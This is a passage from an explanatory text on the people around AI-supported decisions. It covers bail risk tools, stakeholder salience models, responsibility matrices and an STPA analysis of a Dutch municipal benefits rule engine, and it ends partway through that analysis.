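# Stakeholder roles, authority and participation in AI-supported decisions

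## The people around an AI-supported decision

An AI-supported decision is one for which a person or organisation is responsible and to which an AI system contributes a score, an alert or a recommendation. A judge reads a risk score before deciding whether an arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. A doctor reads a program's list of likely diagnoses before proposing a treatment. Welfare offices and child protection agencies use similar tools, and in all these cases a human still makes the decision. Many of the tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, that most risk tools in criminal justice appear to use older statistical formulas rather than machine learning.

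That person is rarely the only one involved. Other people build the tool, adopt it and write the rules for its use, or have to live with the result. The participation structure of the decision is the pattern of roles, expertise, authority, control and exposure among all these people. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) expect that designers who understand this structure can better anticipate how people will receive a tool and whether it will fit into the way they already work.

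### One user and one machine

Much research nonetheless starts from a pair, one person and one tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this pair in symbols, with a judge as the person. Y is what the judge wants to know, such as whether the defendant will be arrested again. The tool's prediction of Y is f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is facts about the case that the tool has no record of, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of the judge's fatigue. The judge then makes a decision D, with or without seeing f(X). This is a clear way to ask whether a tool changes D, and they conclude that tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

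Someone has to supply X, the information the tool uses, and U, the information it lacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees collected X by searching online record systems. A police officer's sworn statement, the defence attorney and the prosecutor supplied much of U. If any of these people did their job differently, the decision could change even if the judge and the formula stayed the same.

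*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), a study of several fields including journalism, medicine and law, found that decision-makers considered other people when weighing whether to use AI. They thought about their employers, whose goals they did not always share, and about patients and clients, whom a tool might stereotype or whose circumstances it might miss. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that workers needed different things from AI depending on whether it supported their own decision, made a decision they then had to explain, or directed the work.

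AI-supported decisions can affect people who never use the system. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built on large language models, uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate an assistant but is still reached by its outputs or actions. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue that efforts to involve people in AI development often stop at those with a direct tie to a system. They count affected parents, who are subject to the decisions, as a direct group in work on child welfare tools, and they credit that work with improving the tools. The people they see missing have looser ties, such as activists and those who contribute data.

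### Six roles and a seventh

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system into six roles, based on what they do, to work out who needs to understand it. One of its examples is a judge deciding on bail. The Dane County trial provides a real case, using a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA gives an arrested person one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an organisation that trains courts in using the tool, researchers built it from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions.

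| Role | What the person or body does | Who holds the role in Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the tool | Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, and the scientists it funded |
| Operator | Gives the tool its inputs and receives its output | Staff of the Clerk's office, who calculate the scores and print them for the judge |
| Decision-maker ("executor" in Tomsett and colleagues) | Makes the decision that the tool informs | The judge |
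| Decision subject | Is the person about whom the decision-maker decides | The arrested person |
| Data subject | Is a person whose data went into building the tool | The defendants in the past cases |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the tool | Researchers who test it; the arrested person's lawyers, if they challenge the decision on appeal |

Tomsett and colleagues call anyone the decision affects a "decision subject". A narrower definition is useful here, with "decision subject" meaning only the arrested person and "affected party" meaning everyone who bears consequences, including the arrested person's family and the victim of the alleged crime.

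One person can hold several roles. A driver who asks a phone for a route operates the app, decides which route to take and has to drive it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. State software produced the scores there and judges read them in an online system, so the judge was close to being both operator and decision-maker. An arrested person whose earlier case was among the 750,000 is a data subject as well as a decision subject. Organisations can also hold several roles. Arnold Ventures, the creator, helped to pay for both trials, so it also had a part in examining the tool. The Dane County results did not favour the tool, however. Imai and colleagues found that giving the judge the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

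It is sometimes hard to say who holds a role. When someone applies for a loan, senior staff may have fixed in advance what follows from each score. Tomsett and colleagues treat the senior staff as the decision-makers in that case, even though the employee at the counter appears to decide, because the employee only passes the decision on. They disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the decision-maker in medicine. The doctor chooses treatment options with the tool's advice and answers to the professional authorities for that choice, but the patient ultimately decides on the treatment. A parent, guardian or attorney may decide for a child or for an adult who cannot. Part of the dispute is resolved by counting two decisions, the doctor's about what to offer and the patient's about what to accept. But the patient's choice is still limited if the patient sees only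 the options the doctor selected using the tool.

The scheme has no separate role for the organisation that adopts a tool. Tomsett and colleagues mention deployment only as one of the creators' tasks, which suits a bank that builds its own model but not Dane County, which did not build the PSA. The PSA's scores follow the same formula everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that these rules can reflect local resources and how much misbehaviour a jurisdiction will tolerate. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties. The deployer, the organisation that uses a tool and sets the rules for its use, is responsible for that difference.

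Later schemes do name the deployer. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) cites a 2021 classification by Langer and colleagues that lists deployers alongside users, developers, affected parties and regulators. The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Drafts of the Act said "user" instead, as Yesiltuna (2026) shows, which makes it harder to distinguish a court that deploys a tool from the clerk who runs it. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so it has little to do with the clerk.

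### Expertise, authority, control, exposure and agency

A role describes what someone does in relation to a tool, but not what that person knows, is allowed to do or stands to lose. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) therefore describes stakeholders by their knowledge, the contexts in which they hold it and their goals. Five terms cover most of the questions one needs to ask about an AI-supported decision.

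Expertise is knowledge or skill that bears on the decision, whoever holds it. The arrested person in Dane County knew more than anyone about their own job, family and years in the area. State law required the judge to consider such ties to the community, but the PSA does not measure them. The judge only sometimes heard about them, usually because a paralegal had interviewed the arrested person and the defence attorney passed on the answers.

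Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. The judge has this authority and may accept, modify or ignore the tool's recommendation. Judges often depart from it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures for Dane County imply that the judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it. Where the judge had not seen it, the decision differed from what the tool would have recommended in 30.1% of cases, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. In Utah, according to Imai and colleagues' figures, judges who had the recommendation went against it in about half of all cases, mostly by demanding cash bail when the recommendation was release without payment. In Dane County, the judge's departures were mostly towards leniency.

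A control relation lets one party direct, limit or reverse what another party or the tool does. A local policy team has this relation to the PSA's output because it writes the matrix that matches scores to conditions of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* gives instructions for writing it. The team's control does not extend to the judge. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* states that judges must remain free to depart from the matrix in individual cases, and advises against rules that automatically move a person to stricter conditions because of the charge.

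Exposure is how much a party stands to gain or lose from the decision. An arrested person who cannot deposit the bail money stays in jail, a risk nobody else in the courtroom faces. High exposure with little control is common beyond bail. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, respondents judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks but assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators. The survey covered AI risks in general, including weapons and cyberattacks, so it offers a parallel to the bail example but is not evidence about bail decisions.

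Formal agency is a recognised power to influence the decision without making it, such as a vote, a veto, a right to be heard or an appeal. The two trials differed in this respect. In Dane County the judge decided at a hearing, where a defence attorney could speak for the arrested person. In Utah the judge made the first decision from paper files, and Imai and colleagues record that no one made a statement, including the defendant, counsel and the prosecution. The tool, the kind of decision and the arrested person's exposure were much the same in both places, and a list of roles would not have shown the difference in formal agency.

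### Four questions and no method

Turchi and colleagues want designers to look beyond individual "users" to people with different roles, expertise, exposure and authority, including those who are affected by a decision but have limited agency in it. They ask who the stakeholders are; how they relate to one another, to the decision and to the AI system; what control relations exist; and what commitments are in place.

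Even deciding who counts as a stakeholder takes some work in the bail case. Ajmani and colleagues trace the word "stakeholder" to the management scholar Edward Freeman, who introduced it in 1984, and give two definitions. The wide one covers everybody who can affect an organisation's purpose or is affected by it. The narrow one covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. An arrested person fits the wide definition but hardly fits the narrow one. Relations among the parties are easier to describe. The prosecutor and the defence attorney oppose each other, the clerk serves the court that the judge presides over, and the policy team has control over the matrix. Turchi and colleagues do not define "commitments", but the case offers several possible examples. A jurisdiction that adopts the PSA agrees to terms of use, and an arrested person whom the judge releases without bail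 signs a promise to come back to court.

Their paper, which grew out of a series of workshops, covers all of this in one paragraph and returns to it briefly in its advice to designers. They give no procedure for answering the questions and no data showing that the answers predict how people will receive a tool. The methods have to come from other fields. Management scholars rate the standing of stakeholders, safety engineers diagram who controls whom, and designers have long worked with the people who will use a product or be affected by it.

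### Before, during and after the decision

It also matters when people take part. Researchers chose the PSA's factors and their weights, and each jurisdiction then decides what to recommend at each score. APPR's *Promoting Success* recommends that community members as well as policymakers inform that local choice. Someone who gets a threshold changed at this stage influences every later case, but has to argue for the change without knowing who those cases will involve.

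When the judge decides, participants can argue about the particular person charged. APPR notes that judges may hear the defence and the prosecution and take input from victims, and says that jurisdictions should give the scores to the person charged and to both sides' lawyers. A defence attorney who has not seen a score can still speak about the client's job and family, but cannot point out that the score wrongly counts someone else's conviction.

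After the decision, the arrested person can try to have it changed. In Utah, a later hearing could modify or overturn the judge's first ruling, and this was the first chance for anyone to respond in person to the file. On appeal, the lawyers become what Tomsett and colleagues call examiners and may investigate how the judge reached the decision. A successful challenge can free the arrested person, but only after they have spent days in jail. The matrix stays the same for the next case unless the policy team decides to revise it.

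## Listing the parties and rating their standing

A policy team revising its release matrix has to decide whom to ask and whose objections should count most. Management scholars have long studied a similar problem in companies. The present sense of "stakeholder" dates to a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, and Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) built a method on it. Freeman's definition is broad and includes people who have no influence over the organisation. Managers have a practical reason to notice people who can help or obstruct the organisation, but they may have no such reason to notice people who only bear the consequences of its decisions. Much of the disagreement over how to rate stakeholders concerns this second group.

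### Compiling the list

Value-sensitive design, an approach to technology that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, separates direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The direct stakeholders of the PSA are the clerk's staff and the judge, while the indirect ones are the arrested person, the family, the victim and the jail officers. A designer who asked only about users would list only court employees. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, makes a similar distinction between end-users and "impacted non-users".

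ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025) uses the terms "direct" and "indirect" differently from value-sensitive design. It classes employees, customers and regulators as direct stakeholders, and society at large and non-profit organisations as indirect. A regulator who never uses the tool is direct in this scheme but indirect in value-sensitive design, so a team has to settle on one meaning before it compares its list with anyone else's.

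*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives British civil servants four steps. First, the project team describes the planned system, its setting and its data. Second, it lists everyone who may affect the project or be affected by it, and checks the list against the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, such as age, disability and race, and against other circumstances that could expose a person to harm. Third, it sketches the likely effects on each group. Finally, it rates the groups. In the bail case, checking circumstances might split "arrested people" into several rows, since three days in jail would do more harm to someone who cares for a small child alone. The team does the first round as desk research and revisits the list after each later assessment of the tool's impact.

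A list of roles can also serve as a checklist. A British defence guide, *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, uses the six roles from Tomsett and colleagues as its headings.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of which stakeholders on a long list will get managers' attention. It became one of the most cited in management research, and *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviewed 57 articles that build on it. In the model, salience is the degree to which managers give priority to competing claims, and it depends on three attributes. Power is the ability to impose one's will on another party. Legitimacy means that a claim or relationship fits what society accepts as proper. Urgency means that a claim is pressing, because delay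 would be harmful or because the matter is critical to the person making it.

Each attribute is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Someone with none of the three is not a stakeholder in this model, and the other seven combinations each have a name.

| Class | Attributes | Possible example in a county that uses the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A media company that could turn voters against the tool but has taken no interest |
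| Discretionary | Legitimacy | The clerk's staff, whose work the tool changes |
| Demanding | Urgency | A salesperson who wants the county to buy a rival tool before the budget closes |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Judges |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | A group that threatens court staff in order to stop releases |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Arrested people |
| Definitive | Power, legitimacy, urgency | A sheriff with a full jail and a seat on the policy team |

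On this account, managers largely ignore parties with one attribute, notice those with two and give priority to those with all three. The attributes depend on perception and can change. For example, the media company stops being dormant when it decides to run a campaign.

A person in jail awaiting trial is clearly a dependent stakeholder. Their claim is urgent because they can lose a job or a home with each day in jail, and legitimate because no court has convicted them. But they cannot change the score, the matrix or the judge's order. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this class with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, in which local residents had urgent and legitimate claims but depended on the Alaskan government and the courts to enforce them. A dependent party gets attention when a more powerful party takes up its claim or when managers choose to attend to it. A defence attorney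 can take up one client's claim at a hearing, and a public defender's office might do so for all its clients when the policy team revises the matrix.

### What the power-interest grid recommends

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the management scholar Aubrey Mendelow's power-interest grid, which sorts parties by their power and interest. In its version of the grid, the University of Birmingham tells staff to engage closely with parties that have a lot of both, keep powerful but uninterested parties satisfied, and spend minimum effort on those with little of either. The instruction for parties with high interest but low power is "keep informed".

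An arrested person falls into that last box. A person who sees the score may spot an error in it, but nobody has to listen if they point it out. The Government Communication Service's *Ensuring Effective Stakeholder Engagement*, a British guide, offers parties in the top box a much larger role through joint planning, partnership agreements and joint research. Even the box for arrested people is uncertain, because "interest" can mean either attention or having something at stake. Someone who has never heard of the PSA pays it no attention, so a team using the first meaning could put that person in the minimum-effort box.

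Other versions of the grid give more attention to parties with little power. URBACT's *Stakeholders power interest matrix*, from a European programme for cities, warns that groups with high interest and little power "require special attention if their interests are to be protected". The Government Analysis Function's *Stakeholder mapping guidance* (2024) has an axis for impact and tells British officials to consult parties with low influence and high impact. If impact there means the project's effect on the party, an arrested person moves from "keep informed" to "consult with" only because the team chose a different template.

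### Adding harm

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth attribute, harm, to power, legitimacy and urgency. Harm is how badly a project could damage a stakeholder's interests, an idea taken from a 2022 paper by Gloria Miller on AI projects. *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects* (2022) argues for treating AI projects separately because they can injure people and affect civil rights on a global scale, and because even a well-designed system can do harm if an organisation deploys it badly.

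Suppose a county's policy team is revising its release matrix while the local jail is over capacity, and the sheriff who runs the jail sits on the team. The table gives one plausible set of ratings. Harm here means only bodily injury or the loss of liberty, a home or an income.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Total | Harm | Total with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | No | 3 |
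| Judges | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | No | 2 |
| Prosecutors | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | No | 2 |
| Arrested people | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Victims of the alleged crimes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Families of arrested people | No | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Clerk's staff | No | Yes | No | 1 | No | 1 |

When harm is left out of the ratings, the sheriff ranks first and arrested people tie with judges and prosecutors. That tie would probably not last, because a judge can insist on a meeting and a person in a cell cannot. When harm is included, arrested people and victims tie with the sheriff and rank above judges and prosecutors. Families reach a total of 2, although this team grants them no claim of their own because they are not parties to the case. In Jauhar and colleagues' reading of Mitchell's model, 2 is the threshold for an important stakeholder. The team still can't use the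 new ranking to decide what to put in the matrix, because including harm raises arrested people and victims by the same amount, and they may want opposite things.

The change also depends on the narrow definition of harm. Miller's list includes damage to trust and reputation. If a person commits a serious crime after release, the reputations of the judge, the prosecutor and the sheriff may suffer. Once the team counts harm for these three, the sheriff has 4 and the judges, prosecutors, arrested people and victims all have 3, so the original order returns at the top of the table. A yes-or-no rating gives bad press the same weight as a month in jail, so a team that includes harm in its ratings has to grade how severe it is.

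The definition of legitimacy also causes problems. Jauhar and colleagues define it as a form of influence that seems justifiable even to those whose behaviour it affects. Arrested people have hardly any influence, so they would score 1, for urgency alone, and adding harm would bring them up to the threshold of 2. Harm makes the most difference to people whose claims the raters doubt. When Jauhar and colleagues discuss a risk tool for Indian courts, they justify attention to prisoners awaiting trial by harm and urgency and do not mention legitimacy. But the stakeholders they call important in this example are civil society groups that can represent these prisoners, so the prisoners still depend on an ally.

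Ratings can affect more than who is invited to take part. Jauhar and colleagues consider weighting votes by each stakeholder's importance, and think that doctors should count for more than ethicists in decisions about a cancer-detection tool. To decide when a party should join a project, they would consider urgency first, expertise second and power last, without treating harm as a separate criterion. They expect this ranking to fail in practice because powerful parties have more control over the process.

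### Who does what: responsibility matrices

Project managers often use a responsibility matrix to set out what each party may do, which a rating does not settle. The matrix has tasks in the rows, parties in the columns and up to four letters in the cells. R (responsible) marks the party that does the work, and A (accountable) marks the party that answers for the result. C (consulted) marks a party whose opinion the others seek, and I (informed) marks a party that is only told about it. According to PMI (2026), the professional body for project managers, the central rule is that each outcome has one accountable owner.

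For the bail decision in Dane County, the clerk's staff would be responsible for the score, and the judge would be responsible and accountable for the release order. The arrested person, who had an attorney at the hearing, would be consulted. In Utah, the judge made the first decision from paper files, so the arrested person would be at most informed.

*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) builds such a matrix into the software for a bank's loan decisions. In this design, each role has its own conversational agent, which gives access only to what that role may see or change. The case goes beyond AI support in the strict sense, because the software issues the loan decision and a business manager is accountable for it. The table shows each role's main access rights and its letters for three of the eight tasks in the matrix.

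| Role | Main access rights | Approving a new version | Individual loan decision | Ethics concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief credit officer | Set company targets; give final sign-off on new tools | I | – | I |
| Business manager | Change the tool's targets; approve or reject versions | A, R | A | I |
| Data scientist | Retrain and test the model | C | – | C |
| Audit manager | Read the full record of any decision | I | – | I |
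| Ethics manager | Flag or remove sensitive data; order retraining | I | – | A, R |
| Customer | Submit data; get an explanation; open an ethics ticket | – | C | – |
| HADA software | Run the tool and pass messages between roles | C | R | C |

The customer has real rights, which many borrowers would welcome. In the scripted demonstration, the bank changes its goal from winning customers to reducing credit losses. A data scientist adds the applicant's postal code to the model because it predicts losses, and the business manager approves the new version in a hurry. A customer who has received a loan then complains that the postal code may stand in for income or ethnicity. The software opens a ticket, and the ethics manager has the postal code removed.

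The matrix gives that customer much less. The customer is consulted on one of the eight tasks, informed on two, and has no letter for the other five. One of those five is ethics concerns, so the person who raised the problem has no recorded right to hear how it ended, although the script includes a software message promising an update. The chief credit officer's position is inconsistent too. Their access rights include final sign-off on new tools, but the matrix lists them only as informed, and in the demonstration the business manager approves the version alone. Such gaps are easier to find when the designers have written everything down, which is a good argument for the method.

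The evidence that HADA works is thin. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta took a public set of 614 loan applications, added postal codes, and ran simulated conversations between software agents. They concede that scripted scenarios limit their conclusions. Experts in credit risk, compliance and data science checked the list of roles in three workshops. No customers appear among the participants, so other people seem to have written the customer's row.

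### Who assigns the ratings

The same problem affects every method here. Jauhar and colleagues call their own ratings subjective and note that project managers or a government department have the authority to decide who counts. They add that the exact category hardly matters as long as a person gets onto the list. That seems to understate the category's importance, because a team with time for only four meetings will hold them with the four parties at the top of the list.

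Leslie and colleagues respond to this by having raters examine themselves. Team members note their age, ethnicity, education, economic background and place in the organisation's hierarchy, and ask how these shape their ability to see whom the tool will affect. A policy team of judges and prosecutors might notice that none of its members has been jailed. The workbook advises such a team to involve people with backgrounds its members lack. It also redefines salience so that a party with a vulnerability the project could affect counts as salient even if it has no power. The amount of involvement depends on how dangerous the project is. These corrections are sensible, but the workbook is training material and does not test whether they change anyone's ratings.

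Rating stakeholders carefully does not help a group that is missing from the list. HADA's demonstration includes a customer who got a loan, but has no role for people in the same postal code who never applied because they expected a refusal. In the bail case, the people with the most to gain or lose from a new matrix are people the police have not yet arrested. The management scholar Sandra Waddock calls groups that cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations, "unvoiced" stakeholders. To prevent such omissions, Leslie and colleagues mention letting community members help compile the list from the start, and Jauhar and colleagues suggest a law that defines who counts as a stakeholder.

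A ministry can call a group a "stakeholder" without giving it any part in a decision. Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025), in *Who’s at stake?*, examined 194 British government documents on technology policy to find out which roles the word creates and which it denies. Guidance does not guarantee participation either. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports disconnects between what published guidance recommends and what developers currently do.

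### Whose purposes the methods serve

A deeper objection is that these methods came from people who advise managers. Mitchell and colleagues set out to explain whom managers notice. A policy team that uses their model as a guide turns a description of managers' habits into a recommendation, and parties without power score lower for the same lack of power that causes others to overlook them. The grid has the same bias, since it reserves partnership for parties that could already cause trouble.

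Public administrators have used the tools for other purposes. *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (Bryson, 2004) recommends them to public managers for finding solutions that are feasible, politically acceptable and good for the community. *What to do when stakeholders matter* (Bryson, Cunningham and Lokkesmoe) describes a project on African American men in Hennepin County, Minnesota, that used at least five analyses, including a power-interest grid and a map for finding the common good. A county can use a grid to identify groups that lack power, just as a company can use one to identify groups it can safely neglect.

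Stakeholder theory also has a moral version. Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston argued in 1995 that the theory describes how firms behave and predicts what will profit them, but that its core is a claim about what firms owe to people. Robert Phillips later distinguished parties to whom an organisation has a moral obligation from parties that matter only because they can affect the organisation or those it has obligations to. On this view, the policy team has a moral obligation to listen to arrested people, but needs to consider the media company only because of what the company might do.

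Critics reply that the moral version gives a manager no way to choose when obligations conflict. Michael Jensen made this complaint about companies, but it applies just as well to a county weighing an arrested person's liberty against a victim's safety. The grounds for the obligation are also disputed. Phillips and Joel Reichart based it on fairness among people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a shared enterprise, which describes a firm's suppliers and employees well but hardly describes someone whom the police have brought to court.

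An account based on dependence fits the arrested person better. Douglas (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, argues that people are at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's choices about an AI system and that decision-maker could wrong or harm them by neglecting a responsibility towards them. The arrested person depends in this way on the team that writes the matrix. In the salience model, this dependence is a sign of low power and lowers the person's rating, whereas Douglas counts it as part of what puts the person at risk.

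## Mapping who controls whom

A low power rating shows that arrested people depend on others, but not on whom or through what steps. Safety engineers can map this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Its central step is to diagram who directs whom and who reports to whom. Engineers first used STPA in industries such as aviation and energy.

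Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain why a list of parts that could fail is not enough. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. When the ferries docked, the rental cars would not start, and they blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed. STPA treats such accidents as failures of control, and it counts laws, managers and working routines as forms of control alongside valves and software, so it can be applied to a welfare office.

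### The steps of the analysis

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything a stakeholder values and considers unacceptable to lose, such as a life, a reputation or private information. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI and defines a loss as a violation or disregard of a stakeholder's value, which can include unfair treatment as well as injury. The analysts then describe hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard because it could lead to a collision, which is a loss.

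Next they draw the control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to steer something else. It steers through control actions, such as commands, approvals and rules, which the diagram shows as downward arrows. Upward arrows show feedback, the information the controller gets back. Parties with more authority sit higher on the page. Pilots, for example, sit above the aircraft's automatic systems and below air traffic control.

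It can be hard to tell control from influence. Leveson and Thomas note that pilots who declare an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but have no authority over it, so the declaration is feedback rather than control. Control does not guarantee obedience, since a pilot may disregard an instruction when safety requires it. A downward arrow therefore means only that one party can give another instructions.

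Every controller also has a process model, its picture of what it controls. If an aircraft's brake software receives no signal of touchdown, it will treat the landed aircraft as still flying and will not brake. People's process models go wrong in similar ways when information is late, false or missing, or when people misread it.

The analysts then look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas give four types: a controller fails to act when it should, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or too late. The description of each action must include its context because braking, for example, is safe after landing but dangerous during take-off.

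Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which trace how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may have a wrong process model or a bad procedure, or may give the right command that nobody carries out. According to Rismani and colleagues, one advantage of this work is that it links each possible harm to the people who could prevent it.

### The Avola study

In August 2026, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at TU Delft published an analysis of this kind, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. It examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when they assess whether people are eligible for benefits. The paper calls the city by a pseudonym, De Gemeente, Dutch for "the municipality". The contractor Bizzomate developed Avola. It is a rule engine that applies conditions its developers have translated from the written law, so it counts as AI only in a loose sense.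 Legal experts check the translation.

The city describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public database with basic information about the algorithms the city uses. The register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones, and it labelled Avola high-risk. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system around Avola people could reconstruct from the register, and what people in different positions would add.

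Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three of them on the governance of algorithms and one as the product owner of Avola, who commissions and manages its development. Two worked for a municipal ombudsman, an office that mediates disputes between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

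The study had five stages. The researchers first interviewed the four city employees and then drafted a preliminary map. In the third stage, the four outsiders discussed what they expected from the register and how it could improve. The fourth stage was two three-hour mapping workshops, one for two of the city employees and one for the four outsiders. Each participant received the draft map on a large sheet of paper and a worksheet of 11 questions, including "Where would you place yourself on the map?" They worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes and continued for another 40. The researchers merged the six resulting maps into one. In the last stage, they did the STPA themselves because they considered the full method too complex for the workshops.

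People added different things depending on where they worked. City employees added the politicians. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked technical questions, such as what type of algorithm Avola was. The ombudsman's staff added least, mainly counsellors and youth support organisations that a resident could turn to for help. They used the map mostly to raise questions, such as whether residents know which of their data the city uses.

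### Reading the diagram for power

The table lists the main control relations that de Troya and colleagues describe. The aldermen also report to the City Council, and the map continues upwards to the Ministry of the Interior and both houses of parliament.

| Controller | What or whom it controls | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Council | Municipal ombudsman | Sets up the office and gives it a mandate to supervise the city | The ombudsman's reports |
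| Aldermen | Product owner and register team | Commission Avola and the register; approve or reject them before use | Results of risk assessments |
| Product owner | Bizzomate | Commissions and manages work on Avola | Documentation about Avola |
| Bizzomate | Avola | Builds the tool and corrects it | Incident reports |
| Quality assurance staff | Caseworkers | Check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified | Caseworkers' written justifications |
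| Caseworker | The benefit decision | Finds the applicant eligible or not | Applicant's data, Avola's recommendation, complaints |

The applicant appears only in the last row, as a source of data and complaints. A party that receives information but has no control action, such as a resident who reads Avola's register entry, is informed but powerless. Leveson and Thomas treat feedback to someone who cannot act on it as a flaw that a diagram can reveal, and an engineer would reroute the feedback. A party with neither information nor a control action may not know that the tool exists. For example, a child in a household that lives on benefits is affected by every decision about those benefits but has no arrow on this diagram.

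Arrows alone do not show how much a party can achieve, so it helps to ask whether each party can change the tool's input, its output or the decision, whether it can have the decision reversed, and whose consent it needs. In the next table, a dash means the study describes no such power.

| Party | Input | Output | Decision | Reversal | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Can update personal data | – | – | Can ask for it | The caseworker's, or a court's |
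| Caseworker | Can spot errors | – | Makes it | Handles complaints about the case | Nobody's, but must justify departures from Avola |
| Product owner | – | Can have the rules changed | – | – | The aldermen's, before a system goes into use |
| Aldermen | – | Can reject Avola before use | – | – | Nobody's, but they report to the City Council |
| Ombudsman | – | – | – | Can investigate and mediate | The city's, for any change |
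| Civil society organisation | – | – | – | Can go to court | A court's |

Only the caseworker has an entry under "decision". This is formal authority, and the diagram can't show how often caseworkers simply follow Avola's recommendation. It does show that quality assurance staff check departures from the recommendation, which is one reason caseworkers might follow it. A caseworker who disagrees with the recommendation has to write a justification for those staff to review, while the study mentions no such check on a caseworker who agrees.

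An applicant can ask the city to reverse a decision, but the city passes the complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have made the mistake. The applicant cannot change Avola's rules, even if those rules cause repeated mistakes. The product owner can have a rule changed for everyone, but the study does not describe how complaints would reach the product owner.

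De Troya and colleagues use the word "control" more loosely. They list "Citizen unable to contest Avola via complaints procedure" among the unsafe control actions, but by the handbook's definition a complaint is feedback, like a pilot's emergency call. Leveson and Thomas say that such mix-ups seldom matter for finding hazards, because the analysts examine missing feedback later anyway. They matter a great deal in a study of power, because someone with a control action can stop a wrong decision, whereas someone with only a feedback channel has to persuade another person to stop it.

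### How the safeguards could fail

The published part of the analysis lists three losses: denial of benefits to an eligible person, a decline in the tool's performance, and the inability to contest a decision. Four scenarios show how these losses could occur, each involving a wider group of people.

The first scenario begins with out-of-date information about an applicant in a government database, a problem that one of the ombudsman's staff raised. Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker approves the refusal, believing that Avola simply applies the law. This process model is wrong because correct rules still give a wrong answer when the data are wrong. According to the register, the caseworker always has the final say. A civil society participant pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, and the researchers suggest that these may include time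 pressure.

If the applicant then complains, the city may correct that case without fixing the cause. According to the city's internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, nobody tracked error rates, so nobody may be comparing complaints to look for a pattern either. In that case, no one asks Bizzomate for a correction, and other applicants get the same wrong recommendation. Bizzomate receives incident reports from Avola, but a participant could not tell whether these cover individual cases or only technical faults.

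In the third scenario, the applicant goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the developers turned the law into rules. The city can hand over the rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" done before the tool went into use. The assessment gives no details of the tests, so the ombudsman cannot judge whether they were adequate.

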